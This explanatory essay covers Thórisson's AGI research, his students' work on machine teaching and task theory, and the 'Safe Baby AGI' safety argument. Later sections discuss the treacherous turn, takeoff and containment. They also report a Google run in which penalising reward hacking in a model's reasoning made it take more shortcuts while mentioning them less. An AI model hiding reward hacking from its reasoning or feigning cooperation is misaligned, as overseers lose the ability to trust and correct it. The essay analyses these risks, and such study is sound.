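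Thórisson's position had not softened by May 2026, when he wrote in *New IIIM Report* (Thórisson, 2026) that current AI could not yet take over a large share of jobs, because most tasks "cannot be performed by statistical information alone". He urged the Nordic and Baltic countries to turn to transparent "small-data AI" instead.

By September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares the model's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. The society published it under its own name, so it should not be read as the opinion of Thórisson, who is a director.

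The most relevant result is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the environment behaves, and plan. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI.

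This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim. Finding one's way in an unfamiliar environment, quickly and without instructions, is close to what Wang means by adapting with insufficient knowledge. A defender could reply that Wang's definition also covers insufficient resources, and that counting actions leaves out the computing time and energy Astra uses on each one. The same model also scored far higher when it could keep its earlier thinking, which suggests that Wang and Thórisson were right to care about continuity. But that continuity came from a change in the set-up around the model, not from a new kind of learner.

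Their best reply is that such models do most of their learning before anyone uses them. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023), which is not by Thórisson's group, makes the same distinction. It describes pretraining as learning that finishes before "real" performance begins, and so only approximates learning over a lifetime. Thórisson's terminology can mislead, because he uses "general self-supervised learning" as another name for cumulative learning (2021), while most researchers use "self-supervised" for the pretraining he considers inadequate.

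The reply is right about what happens after a session ends. Language models in ordinary use do not change their weights, the numbers that store what they learned in training. Astra can't use what it works out in one game in the next session unless someone saves a record and feeds it back in. The ARC-AGI-3 scores don't measure whether a model would still have the skill a month later, or whether learning a second game would improve its play at the first, which is what the tennis-playing robot would have to do.

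It doesn't hold for what happens within a session. In 2019 Thórisson and colleagues ranked neural networks lowest on their scale for timing, as systems that learn once and then apply what they learned. A model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it no longer belongs there. NARS and AERA have shown nothing of comparable breadth. Their main demonstrations involve an interview about recycling, balancing a pole, and shop shelves. The 2026 results are compatible with the view that learning over a lifetime is a separate problem that mainstream methods have not solved, but there is little evidence that solving it requires abandoning those methods.

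Part of the disagreement is about how much task success should count. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), one of the commentaries on Wang's definition, proposed giving it a somewhat larger role, which would bring the definition closer to deep reinforcement learning. By that standard, Astra's benchmark results matter a good deal. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (mathematics) and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), but only 41.4% on AutomationBench.

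Thórisson told *MIT Technology Review* that a valid test of AGI would measure whether a system can learn autonomously, innovate and pursue new objectives, and whether it can explain, predict, create and simulate things. IIIM adds, in its account of the interview, that AERA has these capabilities. On innovation, at least, mainstream AI has a stronger record than AERA. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says, in an account relayed by the AGI Society, that a model more capable than Astra produced the proof and that Astra then formalized and verified it. Thórisson's other objection, that neural networks are too opaque to govern properly, doesn't depend on how well they score.

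## What did Jordi Bieger and other students take up from him?

Thórisson's plan to grow a general intelligence from a small seed does not explain how the seed will learn anything difficult. His doctoral student Jordi Bieger worked on that question. Bieger thought people should teach such a machine, much as they raise children, and he proposed a science of teaching it, called artificial pedagogy. With Thórisson and Wang, he also argued that a good upbringing is the best hope of making the machine safe. Other students worked on attention, analogy and explanation, which Thórisson considers essential to general intelligence.

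### Teaching machines

Bieger studied AI at Radboud University in the Netherlands and moved to Iceland in the spring of 2013 to work on AGI. He spent a short time at IIIM and began his doctorate that fall. *Artificial Pedagogy*, IIIM's announcement of his October 2015 thesis proposal defense, lists Thórisson as his supervisor and Wang, Nivel and Marjan Sirjani as his committee.

Bieger's first paper on teaching, *Raising AI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett, 2014), appeared at AGI-14. It distinguishes a system's potential intelligence, the most it could reach in its lifetime, from its realized intelligence, what it shows at a given moment. Human babies have high potential intelligence but little realized intelligence. *Raising AI* argues that good tutoring closes the gap faster, and that a well-raised system might need less potential to reach the same level.

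They described nine tutoring methods and tried seven of them with Q-learning, a simple technique in which a program keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation and updates it as it receives rewards. The program had to cross a grid, solve a small sliding puzzle, or do both in turn.

| Method | What the tutor does | Tried on |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic rewarding | Gives extra feedback for promising moves | Grid, puzzle |
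| Decomposition | Splits the task into parts and teaches them separately | Grid and puzzle in turn |
| Simplification | Starts with an easy version and makes it harder | Grid, puzzle |
| Situation selection | Picks the situations that give the learner trouble | Grid, puzzle |
| Teleoperation | Takes control of the learner's actions | Grid, puzzle |
| Demonstration | Does the task while the learner watches | Grid |
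| Coaching | Tells the learner what to do at each moment | Puzzle |
| Explanation | Tells the learner beforehand how to approach the task | Not tried |
| Cooperation | Does the task together with the learner | Not tried |

In their published results, all seven methods reduced the number of steps the program needed to reach perfect performance. Some of the help came close to giving the program the answer, as when the tutor forced it to take the right action. The authors present the results as illustrations, "not an experimental study". They also concede that a human tutor can't keep up with a program that takes thousands of steps a second, so training with fewer steps may still take longer.

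They also warn that rewards can misdirect a student. For example, if a chess teacher gives too many points for capturing pieces, the student may pass up a certain win to capture more.

To start with an easier version of a task, a teacher has to know what makes one task easier than another. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) point out that AI has no theory of this. An aircraft engineer can change the wind speed in a simulation and understand how that affects the plane, but AI researchers can't say how a score at a board game relates to a score at answering questions.

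Their outline of a theory describes a world as W = ⟨V, F, S₀, D, R⟩, where V is a set of variables, F the functions that change them over time, S₀ the starting state, D the values each variable may take, and R the relations that always hold. A problem consists of a starting state, goal states to reach and failure states to avoid. It becomes a task when someone assigns it to an agent. The task description includes the agent's body but not its mind, so that researchers can study the task separately from the learner.

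One way to measure a task's difficulty would be to calculate the share of possible action sequences that solve it. This is the chance that an agent acting at random would succeed. If that chance is one in ten for each of two tasks, it is one in a hundred for doing both in a row.

The paper has one worked example. A vehicle of mass 2 has to get from position 2 to beyond position 10 on a frictionless surface in under 5 seconds, starting with 10 joules of energy and finishing with some left. At full power it arrives in 2.863 seconds, but it runs out of energy after the first second. At 0.15 joules per second it keeps 8.52 joules but takes 9.865 seconds. The paper presents these as the fastest solution and an economical one, but neither meets the stated goal, because the first leaves no energy and the second misses the deadline. By the same equations, a steady 2 joules per second would get the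 vehicle there in about 4.2 seconds with about 1.7 joules left. The slip is minor, and it is easy to find because the task is specified so exactly.

Thórisson and colleagues did not test the theory, which they said "does not exist yet" and would have to be built piece by piece. Later students in Reykjavik continued the work. In a 2021 master's thesis, Belenchia outlined a theory of tasks based on cause and effect. Talevi (2023) drew on task theory, cumulative learning and constructivist AI for an account of how a machine could generate meaning.

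*The Pedagogical Pentagon* (Bieger, Thórisson and Steunebrink, 2017) sets out what a full science of machine teaching would have to cover. Its five corners are learners, task-environments (a task together with its surroundings), testing, training and teaching. Testing gets information from the learner, and training gives it knowledge. The teacher uses the test results to decide what the learner should experience next. For example, a chess teacher who doesn't know that a student is deaf will start by talking, notice that this doesn't work, and change methods.

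The pentagon is a way of organizing research, and the paper reports no experiment with it. It offers few testable predictions. Its most useful point may be that when a learner does badly on a test, the teacher has to find out whether the learner lacked the skill, misunderstood the instructions or did not care to do well.

### The argument of "Safe Baby AGI"

Bieger helped organize AGI-15, held in Berlin on July 22–25, 2015. The AGI conference's *Call for Papers* lists him and Alexey Potapov as chairs of the program committee, and they edited the proceedings with Goertzel. The volume has 41 papers, chosen from 72 submissions according to a library's record of the book. dblp's *AGI 2015* lists two papers by Bieger and Thórisson, including a four-page one with Wang that is the group's most direct statement on safety.

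Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015), in *Safe Baby AGI*, were replying to people who wanted to slow or stop AGI research until theorists could guarantee that the result would be safe. They argue as follows:

1. A general system has to cope with situations its designers did not foresee, so it must change with experience. Its conduct then depends on what happens to it as well as on how people built it.
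2. Such a system has limited knowledge and resources, so it makes mistakes, and it lives in a world nobody can fully predict. Even someone with its complete source code could not foresee its behavior beyond the short term. A mathematical guarantee of safety is therefore impossible.
3. Nobody can write down everything an adult mind knows. The first AGI will therefore start out like a baby, with little knowledge and only the resources people give it.
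4. At that stage people decide what it learns. Educating it well is the best hope of making it safe, and studying real systems is the way to find out what works.

The second step is too strong. An engineer who can't predict everything a machine will do may still be able to prove that it will never do certain things. A thermostat with a fixed upper limit won't heat a room past that limit, whatever the weather. AERA's designers relied on such a restriction when they barred the system from rewriting the code that manages its motivations. The argument does work against a guarantee that a system will behave well in every situation, because "behaving well" in an unforeseen situation is hard to define.

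If a system's later conduct can't be predicted from its design, knowing its early education as well doesn't make it predictable. The paper compares the system to a person who may or may not grow up to be a "good citizen", and presents upbringing as the best available method, though not a sure one.

### Would the upbringing last?

A system might behave well only while it is weak. It could learn that people correct or switch off a machine that misbehaves, and cooperate until they no longer can. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which the paper cites, calls this a "treacherous turn".

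Bieger, Thórisson and Wang reply that a baby-level system could not hide its abilities or charm its keepers. They expect people could easily notice it radically improving itself, gathering resources or learning about warfare. They also doubt that a more capable system would think a rebellion worth the risk. It would know that it makes mistakes, that a failed attempt could lead to its destruction, and that even looking into the subject might give it away. It also could not rule out that a more powerful AI was making its own plans.

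The first part of this reply covers only the early stage and doesn't explain how caretakers would recognize when that stage ends. The second part gives a hostile system reasons not to act yet, but these are also reasons to wait until it is stronger, as the objection predicts. The reply is more convincing for a system that has no strong wish to be rid of people. The paper argues that such a system is likely, because a limited mind with many goals might never get around to treating people as rivals, or might see them as partners.

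The authors also consider the objection that the weak stage might be too short to matter, as in a "fast takeoff", where a system of roughly human ability improves itself enormously in seconds, hours or days. They answer that nobody knows whether more intelligence makes further gains easier or harder, and that explosive growth would need new hardware, software, knowledge or skill. People can restrict all of these by confining the system, keeping it in a virtual world, monitoring it or resetting it. The authors add that even the most extreme forecasts involve more than one step between harmless and dangerous, so people would have a chance to intervene.

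An extra step helps only if people can act before the next one. The paper advises letting a system develop only as far as its makers are comfortable with, which is sensible for a single careful laboratory but less useful in a field where several groups compete. The paper does not discuss deliberate misuse. Its precautions also conflict with its teaching plan, because it names learning to read and getting internet access as possible triggers for rapid growth, and a system can hardly get much of an education without reading.

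The hardest objection for Bieger and colleagues is that a machine need not absorb values as a child does. Children are born with a capacity for attachment and a readiness to imitate the people around them, which a machine has only if someone builds them in. The researchers say that people could teach an AI what to value, lead it through stages of moral development, and show it the risks of aggression and the worth of relationships. They cite proposals for each but don't explain why the lessons would change the system's goals rather than its knowledge of people's wishes.

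Two years later the group came closer to conceding the point. In the pentagon paper, Bieger and colleagues warn that a science of machine teaching can't borrow the assumptions of human education, because the range of possible artificial minds is so much larger. Lessons could teach AERA, for example, new ways to satisfy its drives, but its designers would still have to choose the right drives. What the group calls "nature" may therefore matter more to safety than its emphasis on "nurture" suggests.

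### What correction changed in a Google model

A mistake at Google produced some evidence on whether correction changes what a system does or only what it shows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Reward hacking means getting a good score without properly doing the task, like the chess student who collects pieces instead of winning.

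Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention hacking less.

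It was a small run and not part of any model that Google released. The model might have learned the additional shortcuts even without the penalty, but the figures show that training can make a model look better behaved to someone reading its reasoning while its behavior gets worse.

The model was very different from the system Bieger, Thórisson and Wang had in mind. They imagined a learner that starts with little knowledge and gains more under a caretaker's supervision, and they wrote that an AI is unlikely to consider using skills it has never had or practiced. A large language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, including accounts of deception and warfare, before anyone starts correcting its behavior, so it skips the ignorant stage their plan depends on. The correction in Google's run was also an automatic penalty, which is much cruder than the teaching they recommended.

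The finding therefore weakens their assumption that caretakers could easily see what a young system is learning, though it doesn't refute their proposal. *Raising AI* includes rewards and punishments among its methods, and a teacher who punishes visible signs of bad conduct may be removing the evidence. AERA might have an advantage because it stores its knowledge as small, explicit pieces of code that people can inspect without relying on what the system reports. It is unclear whether anyone could still make sense of those pieces in a system with millions of them.

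### Attention, analogy and argument

Helgi Páll Helgason and Arash Sheikhlar each took up an ability that Thórisson's 2012 chapter on constructivist AI lists as missing from hand-built systems. Helgason, who finished his doctorate under Thórisson in 2013, took up attention. He won a Kurzweil Prize in 2012 for a paper with Nivel and Thórisson. The paper's abstract is on Thórisson's homepage.

Helgason and his co-authors object to AGI designs that ignore limits on time and computing power, an objection Steunebrink and colleagues also made a year later. A system needs a way to decide how to use its resources. They call this attention, and they draw on cognitive psychology for a general mechanism that other AGI architectures could use. (In today's language models, "attention" instead means calculating how much each part of a text should affect the processing of another.) The paper proposes a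 design but does not test it. Helgason was also on the AERA team and worked on the system's scheduling of goals and predictions, which is a practical example of the same approach.

Sheikhlar studied how a machine can use analogy to apply what it knows about causes to a new situation. He completed his doctorate in 2024 with a thesis on autonomous causal generalization, and that year he and Thórisson won the prize for best AGI paper at AGI-24 with *Causal Generalization via Goal-Driven Analogy*. Suppose a robot has learned that pushing a cup makes it slide, and now has to move a box. The box differs from the cup in color, shape and weight, and the robot has to judge which differences matter. In a goal-driven analogy, this depends on the robot's goal. Color is irrelevant to pushing but matters for sorting objects by color. Using the goal to judge relevance addresses a gap in the definition of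 cumulative learning, which doesn't by itself specify which old knowledge is relevant to a new task.

Leonard Eberding's paper *Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation*, written with Jeff Thompson and Thórisson, won the AGI Society Prize in 2024. It connects planning with explanation. A system that chooses a plan by weighing arguments for and against it can give those arguments when someone asks why it acted as it did. The paper follows from a hypothesis Thórisson published in 2021, that a machine must generate explanations for itself, mostly causal ones, to learn in a general way without a teacher. A system that reports its arguments would also help with the problem in Google's run, provided that those arguments are the ones that determined its choice.

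Some of these students' co-authors belong to other groups. Peter Isaev and Patrick Hammer were Wang's students at Temple University and worked on NARS. Isaev edited the AGI-24 proceedings with Thórisson and Sheikhlar, and Hammer wrote two of the AGI-15 papers with Wang. Bas Steunebrink and Deon Garrett were Thórisson's colleagues rather than his students. Steunebrink was at the Swiss company NNAISENSE by 2017, and Garrett was third author on *Raising AI*.

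### Use beyond the group

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, showed the clearest outside interest in Bieger's line of work by helping to pay for the task theory paper. Thórisson co-wrote *Error-Correction for AI Safety* for AGI-20 with seven researchers, including Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy had co-written the survey that "Safe Baby AGI" cites for the proposal to slow or stop AGI research, so by 2020 Thórisson was working with someone from the other side of that debate. Cisco's Hugo Latapie also co-wrote a 2023 paper on machines that explain themselves, a year before Eberding's prize.

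These collaborations and grants are weaker evidence than an independent team adopting the methods would be. The spread of similar methods in mainstream AI also does not show that Bieger influenced it. For instance, training a network on easy examples before hard ones was already known as curriculum learning, and Bieger and colleagues cite a 2009 paper on it by Yoshua Bengio and others.

Bieger later moved to Delft University of Technology, where he worked on a platform for large online discussions that is meant to help people think critically and reflect on their moral values. His undated biographies on the edX and TU Delft websites still describe him as a final-year doctoral candidate at Reykjavik, researching artificial pedagogy and the evaluation of general-purpose AI.
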